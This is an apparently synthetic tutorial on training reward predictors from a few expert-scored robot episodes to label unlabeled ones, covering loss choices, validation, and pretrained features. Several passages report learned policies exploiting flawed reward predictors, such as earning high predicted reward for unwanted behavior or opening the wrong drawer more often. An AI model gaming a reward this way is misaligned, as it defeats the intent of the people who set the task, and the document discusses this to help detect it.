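# Reward predictors trained on a few labeled episodes to score unlabeled ones

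## The setting: few scored episodes, many unscored ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, learns from numerical feedback how to act. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action, after which the state changes. The rule by which it picks is the policy, written π(a|s) for the probability of taking action a in state s, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. One complete attempt at a task, from start to end, is an episode. The feedback is the reward, a number that may arrive at every step or only once, when the episode is over. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, and training looks for a policy whose average return is as high as possible. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, use the standard formula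 for this aim:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the episodes the policy produces, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, an episode's return is its score.

Textbook treatments assume that the reward is always available, like the points in a video game. In many practical problems, somebody has to work out the reward, which takes far more work than producing the behavior. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a generative model can list billions of candidate molecules, but confirming that one of them can be made, binds to its target and is not toxic takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025)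 describes a robot that waters house plants and gets its feedback from the residents. When they are away, the plants still need water, but the robot observes no reward.

Suppose a household robot has to clear a kitchen table. Its engineers have recorded 2,000 episodes, including the camera images, joint positions and actions at every step. An expert has watched 60 of these, picked at random, and given each a single score from 0 (nothing useful done, or something broken) to 1 (table clear, dishes whole). This score is the true reward. The 60 scored episodes are labeled, and the other 1,940 are unlabeled. The engineers use 40 of the labeled episodes to fit a reward predictor, a model that takes in an episode and outputs an estimated score. They hold out the other 20 as a calibration set, to measure later how far the predictor's estimates are from the expert's scores.

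The robot is invented, but a labeled share of 3 percent is realistic. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues studied three manipulation tasks on real robots at DeepMind. They collected human judgments on 585 to 1,201 episodes per task, or 1.6 to 3.2 percent of datasets of about 37,000 episodes. They had many more labels than the 40 scores in our example, and each label was richer because annotators drew a curve of progress over a 20-second episode of up to 200 steps.

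### The four-step loop

The method that uses the unlabeled episodes has four steps.

1. An expert scores a few episodes.
2. The engineers fit a reward predictor to those scores.
3. They run the predictor on every unlabeled episode and write its estimate where the true reward is missing. These estimates are the imputed rewards.
4. They train a policy on all the episodes with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats the imputed rewards much as it would treat real ones.

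In the simplest version of step 2, we choose the parameters of the predictor R̂ to minimize the squared error Σ(yᵢ − R̂(τᵢ))² over the 40 fitting episodes, where τᵢ is the record of episode i and yᵢ is its score. Step 3 then gives each of the other 1,940 episodes the predicted score R̂(τᵢ).

The setting is offline when all the data exist before training starts. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) studied this setting with a simulated robot arm, using around 8,000 logged episodes for each of four tasks. The policy does not act while it trains, which helps when robot time is expensive or a bad action could hurt someone. The experiments used two kinds of label. An episode-level label shows that the arm succeeded at some point, but not when, while a timestep-level label gives a reward for every frame. Timestep-level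 labels take far more work to produce, and the team used them for only 16 to 47 episodes per task, compared with 181 to 371 for episode-level labels. The kitchen robot's 60 scores are also episode-level labels, but they are graded rather than marking only success.

In the online setting, new episodes keep arriving and the loop repeats. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes in parallel: the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, people judged short clips of its latest behavior, and the predictor was updated to fit all the judgments so far. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Cabi and colleagues combined the offline and online settings. They trained offline, ran the policy on the robot, scored some of the new episodes and started again, typically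 two or three times per task. The repeats were needed because early policies often exploited the predictor, earning high predicted reward for behavior nobody wanted.

An online agent can also decide when to request a score. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that see a reward only if they accept a query cost. Calculating the long-term value of observing a reward is intractable even in multi-armed bandits, the simplest problems of this kind, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulated their plant-watering robot with a query cost of 0.2 and a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant. An agent with a learned reward predictor soon stopped requesting rewards and continued to water well, while an agent that treated every unseen reward as zero never stopped requesting them.

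### Where the problem comes from

Paul Christiano described the idea in an informal 2016 essay, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning". The name comes from semi-supervised learning, the older practice of training a model on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, drew heavily on the essay. It placed the idea under "scalable oversight", the problem of training an agent towards a goal that is impractical to check often. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The true measure of the robot's work is how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training episode.

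In their definition, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. The labels may fall at random, or the agent may request them. The baseline is to discard the unlabeled episodes and learn from the rest, which is generally very slow. The hope is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label. The first approach they list is to fit a reward predictor. Because estimated rewards are less trustworthy than known ones, they say the training should weight them accordingly or include an uncertainty estimate. Other approaches they list use the unlabeled episodes without estimating rewards, for instance to learn how the environment responds to actions.

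They suggested a first experiment that would reveal the reward on a random 10 percent of episodes in simple balancing tasks. Nine years later, *TraPO* (2025) reported performance close to full supervision with 10 percent of the labels on the much harder problem of training language models to reason. But it scores the unlabeled questions by how consistent the model's own answers are, so it supports the general idea of learning from few labels more than it supports using a fitted reward predictor.

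Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same name to a different problem. They treat whole settings, rather than single episodes, as labeled or unlabeled, so scored episodes can be plentiful but come from only a few settings. For example, a self-driving car can get its reward for any number of episodes on closed test courses, but never on city streets. The kitchen robot would face this version if the expert had scored episodes from one kitchen and the robot then had to learn in others.

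As a comparison for their own method, Finn and colleagues tested the plain method of fitting a predictor in the labeled settings and then training a policy on its output in the unlabeled ones. In a task where a simulated animal jumps over a wall, the plain method succeeded 73 percent of the time, against 56 percent for a policy trained in the labeled settings alone. In a task of steering around an obstacle, it did worse, at 29 percent against 65. The predictor's errors can't fully explain the second result, because a policy with access to the true reward everywhere succeeded only 36 percent of the time. Finn and colleagues' own method infers the reward from the agent's successful behavior in the labeled settings and from its unlabeled experience, and it reached 79 percent in both tasks.

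### Scores and comparisons

The expert in the kitchen gives scores. A large part of the literature on learned rewards uses pairwise comparisons instead: a person watches two clips and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If R̂(A) and R̂(B) are the predicted rewards of clips A and B, summed over their length, the model sets the probability that the person prefers A to

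P(A preferred to B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B))

and fitting adjusts R̂ until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. Dividing through by exp R̂(A) shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters. Predicted rewards of 2 and 1 give clip A a 73 percent chance of winning, and so do 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore leave the level of the reward open, and Christiano and colleagues had to fix it by hand, shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

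A good reason to accept this loss is that Cabi and colleagues found their annotators agreed closely on which moments of an episode were better than others, but were often inconsistent about the overall scale. They therefore trained the predictor to order the frames of an episode correctly and to separate successful frames from unsuccessful ones, rather than to fit the drawn values directly. Having one expert score all 60 kitchen episodes removes disagreement between annotators, but the expert may still grow stricter or more lenient over time.

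Scores give the reward's absolute level a meaning, which comparisons do not. If a predictor estimates 0.7 and the expert's score is 0.5, the error is 0.2 on the expert's scale. A reward of 1.3 learned from comparisons can't be checked this way. Much of the evidence on uncertain reward predictors comes from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues, for example, fitted an ensemble of predictors and normalized each one separately before averaging. Without that step, two predictors could differ by a constant and still predict the same human choices. When predictors are fitted to scores, a constant difference means they give different estimates of how good the episodes are, so results about ensemble disagreement in one case may not carry over to the other.

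Even when a reward is a single number, its meaning varies. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort 114 reward models for robots by what their outputs represent, and find that success probabilities, degrees of completion, preference utilities and expected future returns are all called rewards. The kitchen score is a grade for the finished episode, not a measure of progress at a given moment.

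### Uncertainty and distribution shift

A predictor fitted to 40 scores will be wrong about many of the other 1,940 episodes. Some of the error comes from the labels. If the expert scores the same recording twice and gives 0.6 and then 0.7, no predictor can match both. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when no labeled episode contains a wine glass and the predictor has to score one that does. In an example from Mohammedalamen and Bowling, not knowing how a die is weighted is epistemic uncertainty, while not knowing the next roll of a die with a known weighting is aleatoric. How much uncertainty is aleatoric can depend on what the engineers record. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring additional features can reduce it. For example, a microphone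 that picks up the crack of a plate might explain low scores that look random on camera.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that shrinks with more data, fails unless one specifies where the data come from. In the paper's counterexample, every label comes from one region, where labels are coin flips. The label in a second region depends on a hidden fact that does not affect labels in the first. Any number of labels from the first region therefore leaves the uncertainty about the second unchanged, but a single label from the second removes it. If a small share of the labels comes from the second region, the number of labels needed to remove the uncertainty is inversely proportional to that share.

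If wine glasses appear in 1 percent of the kitchen robot's recordings, the dataset holds 20 such episodes, and the chance that 40 randomly chosen episodes include none of them is about two in three. Scoring another episode with a plastic cup will not help much, so the expert has to score one with a wine glass.

Distribution shift is the difference between the episodes used to fit the predictor and those it has to score. Amodei and colleagues warn that a machine learning system facing such a shift may perform badly while appearing confident. The expert scored a random sample of 60 episodes, so the other 1,940 recordings do not differ from them systematically, though such a small sample may not cover every kind of episode. Systematic shift arises when training a new policy changes how the robot behaves. The new episodes may then look like nothing in the recordings, so the predictor's accuracy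 on the old episodes is a weak guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

A common measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and an old policy π₀ in a given state s it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

summed over the actions a, and one then averages over states. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the old policy gripped a cup from the side half the time and from above half the time, and the new one grips from the side nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense. It becomes infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. Finn and colleagues use it as their distance between policies and cap it during training, so that the controllers they train for particular starting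 positions stay close to one overall policy.

A cap of this kind limits how much the behavior changes, so it limits the predictor's errors only indirectly. The robot could take a quite different route around the kitchen without making its episodes harder to score. A slightly firmer grip is a small change by this measure, but it might crack glasses, which happens in none of the labeled episodes.

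## Fitting a reward predictor to a small set of labels

The engineers have 40 scored kitchen episodes to fit the reward predictor. If each lasts 400 time steps, they have 16,000 camera frames but only 40 judgments from the expert. A neural network can easily memorize 40 judgments, so the main difficulty is fitting one that also scores the other recordings accurately.

### One score per episode or one per time step

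The simplest predictor takes in a whole episode and outputs one number, as the expert did. A reward at every step tells a policy more about which actions helped, so the engineers may prefer a predictor r̂(s, a) that scores single steps. They can fit one without any step labels by asking the step rewards of each episode to add up to its score:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₜ r̂(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ))²

A score of 0.6 can be divided over 400 steps in infinitely many ways, and only differences between episodes show which division is right. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns a policy from n labeled episodes of H steps. The policy falls short of the best one by at most about H²√(C/n), where C is small if the recordings cover what the best policy does. To come equally close to the best policy, learning from one score per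 episode takes about H times as many episodes as learning from rewards at every step. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even with two actions and no randomness in how the environment responds, though an ordinary task may be much easier.

These results assume that the score is a sum. The kitchen score is only partly a sum, since one broken plate spoils an otherwise good episode. For tasks where every step must succeed, Ren and Xie prove that learning can take on the order of 2^H episodes. A failure in such a task shows that some step went wrong but not which one, like a wrong guess at a combination lock. If the expert can note when the plate broke, doing so is worth the few extra seconds.

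The scale used for the labels also affects how well the trained policy performs. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fitted predictors to three kinds of episode label on simulated arm tasks: success or failure, continuous progress from 0 to 1, and progress in five grades. Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on predicted success or failure did much worse. They chose five grades because people apply them more consistently than a continuous scale. The kitchen expert could likewise grade each episode 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

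### Squared error or cross-entropy

The previous section fitted the predictor by squared error. The main alternative for scores between 0 and 1 is cross-entropy, also called log-loss. For a prediction x and a score y it is

ℓ(x, y) = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x)

Suppose the network ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and predicts 0.01 for a perfect episode. The squared error is 0.98 and the log-loss is 4.6, but the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is about 50 times larger with log-loss. This is because the sigmoid is nearly flat at that point, which shrinks the gradient of squared error but not that of log-loss. Training therefore corrects a confident mistake faster with log-loss.

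Log-loss is best known for yes-or-no labels but also works for graded ones. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that its expected value, like that of squared error, is lowest when the prediction equals the average score. Minimizing absolute error gives the median instead. If the expert scores three indistinguishable episodes 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1 and the average is 0.67. Training a policy to maximize its average reward requires the average.

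Ayoub and colleagues also argue that log-loss leads to better decisions. A policy that picks the action with the highest predicted reward falls short of the best policy by at most the sum of two mean absolute errors, one on the actions it picks and one on the best actions. This bound is tighter than one using root mean squared error, which is never smaller than the mean absolute error. They construct a problem with one common and one rare situation, in which the absolute error falls as 1/n under log-loss but can fall as slowly as 1/√n under squared error. The advantage appears when the best policy earns close to the maximum reward. Their experiments cover only one task, balancing a pendulum, so this is more a reason to try log-loss first than proof that it will do better.

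A third option is to divide the range into bins and have the network output a probability for each. Its prediction is the average of the bin centers, weighted by those probabilities. Each training score is split linearly between the two nearest centers, so with centers at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a score of 0.6 becomes a target of 60 percent on 0.5 and 40 percent on 0.75. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this split with ten bins for a reward model fitted to about a million recordings. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes a smoother version, which gives the bin centered at zᵢ a weight proportional to exp(−(zᵢ − y)²/2σ²), where y is the score and σ sets how widely the weight spreads. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), networks trained on bins overfitted less than networks trained on squared error when the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, but those networks predicted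 future returns from large datasets. With 40 scores, ten bins get only four examples each on average, so a single sigmoid output is the safer start.

### What goes into the predictor

A predictor that takes in the whole episode can catch mistakes that the last frame doesn't show, such as a glass that broke while the table was being cleared and then rolled out of view. But it can also pick up cues unrelated to quality, such as the episode's length. In the simulated arm recordings of Konyushkova and colleagues, an episode stops 20 steps after the arm solves the task, or at step 400, so sorting the recordings by length would identify nearly all of the successes. Their predictors scored single time steps, so they could not use length. Robometer takes in whole recordings, but it always samples eight frames from each so that length cannot stand in for quality.

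Other cues are harder to spot. If the expert happened to score the best episodes on a sunny day, sunlight predicts a high score. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) uses a constraint from an earlier method, TRAIL, against such cues. The constraint keeps the predictor from telling successful demonstrations and other episodes apart by their first ten observations, because nothing has happened by then that could make an episode good or bad.

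Actions are worth including when the camera misses something important, such as how hard the gripper squeezed. In *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Huang and Sun (2025) fit two networks, one to the state and action and the other to the next state, and average their outputs. But each extra input can also correlate with the 40 scores by chance. The engineers can fit the predictor with and without actions and keep them only if they help on episodes not used for fitting.

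### Splitting the data and limiting the fit

That comparison is only fair if the engineers split the data by episode. If they pool the 16,000 frames and set aside a random fifth for validation, about 96 percent of the validation frames will have an almost identical immediate neighbor in the fitting set. A network that has memorized the 40 episodes will then do very well in validation but badly on a new episode. All frames of an episode have to go on the same side of the split, and if several episodes come from one session with the same dishes and lighting, it is better to keep them together too.

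With only 40 episodes, setting aside a fixed share for testing wastes labels, so the engineers use cross-validation. They divide the episodes into five groups of eight, fit on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. They use the average result to choose the loss, the inputs and the other settings, and then fit once more on all 40. They must not use the calibration set of 20 for these choices. If they try thirty predictors and keep the one that does best on the calibration set, part of its good result will be luck.

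The simplest way to limit a fit is ridge regression. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use it for rewards of single steps, and it works equally well for whole episodes. It describes each episode by a list of numbers φ, called features, which usually come from a network trained beforehand on other data. The predicted reward is the weighted sum φᵀθ, and the weights θ minimize

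Σᵢ (φᵢᵀθ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

If there are more features than labels, many choices of θ match all the scores exactly. The second term resolves this by penalizing large weights, and a larger λ makes the weights smaller. With a single feature that always equals 1, the prediction is the sum of the scores divided by n + λ. If λ = 1 and the average score is 0.5, the prediction is 0.49 for 40 labels but only 0.4 for four. Ridge regression thus pulls predictions towards zero when labels are few, and a score of zero means a ruined episode. Subtracting the average score before the fit and adding it back afterwards pulls predictions towards the average instead.

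Early stopping has a similar effect for a neural network. The engineers end training when the error on held-out episodes stops falling. With only eight held-out episodes, the error curve is noisy, so they should average the five curves from cross-validation and stop the final fit at the point where the average error is lowest. Żołna and colleagues also alter the input images at random during training, because a network trained on a handful of demonstrations can get a perfect training score by memorizing them and giving everything else zero.

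### When successes are rare

If only 4 of the 40 episodes are successes, a random group of eight contains none of them 39 percent of the time, so the engineers should deliberately spread the successes across the groups. They may also want to give successes more weight in the loss, because otherwise a predictor that always outputs a low number gets a fairly low loss. Robometer's success output uses such weights, since only the last frame of each training clip counts as a success.

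Weighting successes more heavily than failures raises the predicted chance of success. If each of the 4 successes counts nine times as much as a failure, an episode with a true 10 percent chance of success gets a prediction of 50 percent. This doesn't matter for ranking episodes, but it does if the engineers add the prediction to the data as a reward. They can correct the prediction by dividing its odds by nine.

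Large robot datasets usually have too few failures, because people mostly record demonstrations that worked. Lee and colleagues made 54,135 extra examples from such data by pairing a recording with an instruction it does not fulfill, or by cutting it off early so that the task is only partly done. Robometer also plays part of a recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The kitchen engineers could cut a few good recordings short, but they should ask the expert to score the results, because a half-cleared table may deserve 0.5 or 0.2 and they would otherwise be training the predictor on a guess.

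### Using unlabeled episodes in the fit

The fit so far doesn't use the 1,940 unlabeled episodes, but several methods include them by giving them provisional labels. Most of these methods start with a few successful episodes, such as demonstrations, and many unlabeled ones, which include both successes and failures. The reward is 1 at a time step where the task is solved and 0 at every other step.

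The crudest method, SQIL, fits no predictor at all. It gives every time step of a demonstration a reward of 1 and every other time step a reward of 0. ORIL, the method of Żołna and colleagues, uses the same numbers as labels for fitting a predictor R:

L = E_demo[−log R(s)] + E_unlabeled[−log(1 − R(s))]

Many of the zeros are wrong, because some unlabeled episodes succeeded. The method can still work because the best R for this loss is p/(p + q), where p is how common a state is in the demonstrations and q is how common it is in the unlabeled episodes. Suppose a quarter of the unlabeled episodes are successes that look like the demonstrations. A state seen only in successes is then four times as common in the demonstrations as in the unlabeled set, so its predicted reward is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A state seen only in failures gets 0, so R still ranks the two correctly despite the wrong labels.

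This holds only while the predictor generalizes. A network that memorizes its data reproduces the wrong zeros it was trained on. Żołna and colleagues therefore fit the predictor on half of the unlabeled episodes and train the policy on all of them. They also correct the loss with positive-unlabeled learning. If a share η of the unlabeled set is successful, they can estimate the loss on true failures by taking the loss on the whole unlabeled set and subtracting η times the same loss on the demonstrations. This requires a value for η, and the unlabeled successes have to resemble the demonstrations.

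ORIL has a second source of wrong labels: the early part of a demonstration, before the task is solved, also gets a 1. Konyushkova and colleagues' time-guided reward changes this by picking a time t₀ and giving the demonstrations 0 up to that point and 1 after it:

L = E_demo, t≤t₀[−log(1 − R(s))] + E_demo, t>t₀[−log R(s)] + E_unlabeled[−log(1 − R(s))]

One t₀ serves all episodes, so it is too early for some and too late for others. A refinement step deals with this. The researchers split the data into halves A and B and fit one predictor to each. They run the predictor from B on the episodes in A, take its estimates as new labels, and fit a new predictor for A to them:

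L_A = E_A[−R_B(s) log R_A(s) − (1 − R_B(s)) log(1 − R_A(s))]

They do the same in the other direction and repeat the exchange several times. The exchange matters because predictor B was not trained on the episodes in A, so it cannot have memorized their incorrect zero labels. If it has learned to recognize a solved task, it gives a high reward to successes in A that had been labeled as failures.

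If some demonstrations have true labels at every time step, the reward predictor can be fitted to those demonstrations alone, which Konyushkova and colleagues call sup-demo. Their other version, sup-and-flat, adds the remaining episodes and labels every time step in them zero. Sup-and-flat has the same last term as ORIL, but its labels on the demonstrations are correct.

Recent methods rely less on blanket zeros. Robometer labels frame t of a T-frame expert recording with progress t/T. Failed recordings without scores get no progress label and are used only in comparisons, where the expert recording of the same task counts as the better one. Li, Huang and Sun train the predictor on its own answers. They distort an input slightly and then strongly, and if the predictor is confident on both versions, they train it to give the same answer for the strongly distorted version as for the slightly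 distorted one. In the games and robot tasks with the rarest rewards, this led to up to twice the peak scores of methods that learned only from labeled steps.

### A controlled comparison on four arm tasks

Konyushkova and colleagues compared these fits under the same conditions. The simulated arm had to put an object into a box, insert one object into another, slide an object, or stack a banana, and both the predictors and the policies took small camera images as input. Half of the logged episodes for each task were available for fitting the predictor. They trained the policies with Critic-Regularized Regression (CRR), an offline algorithm, and compared them with CRR trained on the true reward and with behavior cloning, which imitates the demonstrations. Behavior cloning scored between a third and two thirds as high as CRR with the true reward.

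| Fit | Labels on demonstrations | Labels on other episodes | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 1 at every step, no predictor | 0 | Good on the box task, worse than cloning on insertion and slide |
| ORIL | 1 at every step | 0 | Much better than cloning |
| Time-guided, refined | 0, then 1 after t₀, then refined | 0, then refined | Among the best on all four tasks |
| Sup-demo | True reward at every step | Not used | Sometimes no better than cloning |
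| Sup-and-flat | True reward at every step | 0 | Close to CRR with the true reward |

The first three rows used 181 to 371 labeled episodes per task, and the last two used only 16 to 47. The clearest result is the difference between the last two rows, which use the same labels and differ only in how they use unlabeled episodes. Sup-demo seldom matched sup-and-flat, even with eight times as many labels, and sup-and-flat did about equally well with every number of labels tried. Refining the time-guided labels hardly changed the best policies but improved the bad ones, so a poor choice of settings reduced performance less.

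The label counts exclude another 59 to 101 episodes per task that were labeled at every time step to choose between predictors. That is more than sup-and-flat used for fitting. The researchers selected one predictor by each of three metrics and showed the best of the resulting policies. Someone with only 16 labeled episodes in total could not have made that choice and would probably have ended up with a worse policy.

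The choice of policy algorithm mattered as much as how well the reward predictor fit. Konyushkova and colleagues gave one of their learned rewards to two policy algorithms, CRR and D4PG. CRR performed about as well as it did with the true reward on all four tasks, while D4PG failed completely. Both train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. CRR uses the critic only to select which recorded actions to imitate. In its basic form, it imitates only those the critic rates above the policy's own choice. D4PG moves the policy towards whatever action the critic rates highest, including actions that appear nowhere in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) likewise explains that following the critic directly is risky because its estimates for such actions have little or no data behind them.

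Żołna and colleagues also got returns close to zero from D4PG with a learned reward. D4PG was the weaker algorithm with the true reward too, scoring reasonably on only two of the four arm tasks. Cabi and colleagues used D4PG successfully with a learned reward on real robots, but they had several times more labels and repeated rounds of new data.

A good policy trained with CRR or another offline algorithm is only weak evidence that the reward predictor is good. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline algorithms on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. On many standard datasets the policies were still good, and sometimes better than those trained on the true reward. Offline algorithms tend to avoid situations missing from the data, so if the data come mostly from sensible behavior,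 the resulting policy can be decent whatever the rewards. The arm tasks seem to depend more on the rewards, since CRR with the crude SQIL rewards did worse than cloning on two of them. The kitchen engineers can check whether their predictor contributes anything by training one policy on random rewards and seeing whether it clears the table as well as the others.

### Which validation numbers to trust

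Konyushkova and colleagues first tried to choose predictors by accuracy and by recall, the share of true successes that the predictor finds. Both failed because successful time steps are rare. If 20 steps out of 400 are successes, a predictor that always outputs 0 is 95 percent accurate, and one that always outputs 1 has perfect recall. The validation loss was also misleading, because it used the provisional labels. It penalized predictors for recognizing an unlabeled success, whose provisional label is 0.

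They switched to three metrics, computed on the extra episodes with true labels. Precision is the share of predicted successes that are real. The F-score combines precision and recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both over all possible thresholds. Predictors that scored very high on these metrics reliably led to good policies. Below that level, the metrics were only weakly related to policy quality, and on the insertion task some ORIL predictors with low scores still produced useful policies.

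For graded scores like the kitchen's, mean absolute error is a sensible first measure, compared with the error of always predicting the average score. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a predictor's accuracy on held-out episodes, measured this way, and the performance of the policy trained on it. Most of their predictors were the same model at different stages of training, including before any training, so their quality varied widely. A high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among several decent predictors. The error estimate is also uncertain with 20 calibration episodes. If the error averages 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.12 across episodes, the 95 percent margin is about plus or minus 0.05.

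A second useful measure is how accurately the predictor ranks whole episodes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because training a policy for every candidate reward would take too much compute. But Shang, Strauss and colleagues show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that, for language models, ranking accuracy is often a poor guide to how good the final policy will be, because it counts all errors alike. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect. An unfairly low reward for a mediocre output can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. Their versions of the metric, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predicted the result better, though sometimes still weakly.

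A reward predictor can also score well on average while missing the error that matters most. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer on a robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer gave a randomly chosen success a higher reward than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. For failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54 percent, barely better than chance. The average stayed high because these episodes made up only 17 percent of the failures, and Robometer ranked successes above the other failures about 91 percent of the time. When the policy was trained on this reward, wrong-drawer episodes rose from 14 to 25 percent of all episodes.

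As a remedy, Luo and colleagues run the starting policy, sort its failures by type, and compare each type's average predicted reward with the average over all episodes. Wrong-drawer episodes averaged 0.61, against 0.32 overall, which was a sign of the coming increase. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In the kitchen, the failure to look for is the robot sweeping the dishes onto the floor, since that also leaves a clear table. The 20 calibration episodes may include one or two of these at most. Luo and colleagues labeled 120 to 512 episodes for their check, though sorting failures by type takes less care than scoring them.

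The episodes for any of these tests should come from the policy about to be trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other policies' outputs can mislead. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), the same progress predictor scored 0.95 at separating good episodes from bad ones when they came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and 0.87 when they came from one trained by imitation. For a predictor of task completion, the two scores were 0.80 and 0.66.

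## Pretrained representations and how many labels they save

The features φ for ridge regression come from a pretrained encoder, often one trained on images from the web, and are called a pretrained representation. A good encoder already produces different features for a cup and a plate, or for a full table and an empty one. The 40 kitchen scores are then needed only to fit the weights that combine these features into a score.

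### Why fewer labels are enough

Suppose the expert's score is a weighted sum of k features plus random noise with variance σ². If the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, n labels determine each weight with a variance of about σ²/n. The k errors add up in the prediction, so its squared error, beyond the noise in the scores themselves, is about

σ² k / n

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then with 10 useful features and 40 labels the formula gives 0.01 × 10/40 = 0.0025, a typical error of 0.05. With 1,000 features the typical error is 0.5, and a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every episode is never off by more than that. The formula doesn't strictly apply when there are more features than labels, but having too many features for the number of labels is still a real problem. Getting back to an error of 0.05 would take about 4,000 labels, twice the number of episodes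 the engineers have recorded.

Most encoders output hundreds or thousands of features, so what matters is how many of them the fit really uses. For ridge regression with penalty λ, this effective dimension is

k_eff = Σⱼ sⱼ / (sⱼ + λ)

Here sⱼ is the sum of the squared feature values along direction j over the labeled episodes, after the features are rotated into uncorrelated directions. Forty episodes can differ in at most 40 directions. If s is 99 in 10 of these and 1/9 in the other 30, and λ is 1, the effective dimension is 9.9 + 3 = 12.9, even with 1,000 features. But the penalty shrinks the fitted weights along the 30 weak directions to a tenth of their unpenalized size, so damage that changes the features only slightly will hardly change the predicted score.

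The unlabeled episodes can help too. The engineers can run the encoder on all 2,000 recordings, find the 10 directions in which the features vary most, and fit the predictor to those alone. Finding the directions requires no scores, but the largest differences between recordings may come from daylight rather than the robot's work.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (2020) proves a version of this argument for features learned from data. With d raw inputs, k learned features, n₁ pretraining examples and n₂ task labels, the squared error is, up to constants and logarithms, σ²(kd/n₁ + k/n₂). The large number d appears only in the term that shrinks with more pretraining data, so the new task needs on the order of k labels instead of d. The proof assumes that the new task depends on the same k features as the pretraining tasks.

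### Errors that labels cannot repair

When that assumption fails, the squared error is closer to b² + (σ² + b²)k/n, where b² is the error that remains with the best possible weights. More labels shrink only the second term. Suppose the encoder works on images too small to show whether a glass is cracked. Two episodes that differ only in the crack then have the same features, but the expert scores one 1 and the other 0.2. The predictor has to give both the same score, and the best choice, 0.6, is off by 0.4 for each, however many such pairs the expert scores. An ensemble whose members share the encoder has the same error, so its members may all give the same wrong score.

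Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, measured how well different features predict success. They used ridge regression on 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed episodes of a simulated robot arm to predict a number that rises towards 1 as a success approaches and stays at 0 in failed episodes. Features from the image encoder DINOv2 explained 69 percent of the variance on held-out episodes, and features from several robot policies explained 70 to 76 percent. The robot's own joint and gripper readings, which don't show where the objects are, explained only 20 percent. These readings are just a few numbers, so a shortage of labels can't be the reason. A random projection, which involves no pretraining, reached 56 percent, so pretraining accounts for only part of the pretrained features' performance.

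The choice of encoder is therefore worth testing. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares 14 frozen image encoders on 21 robot tasks. It uses published results for policies whose reward was the distance between the encoder's features for the robot's images and its features for an expert's images. An encoder score that can be computed without training a policy correlated strongly with the success of those policies.

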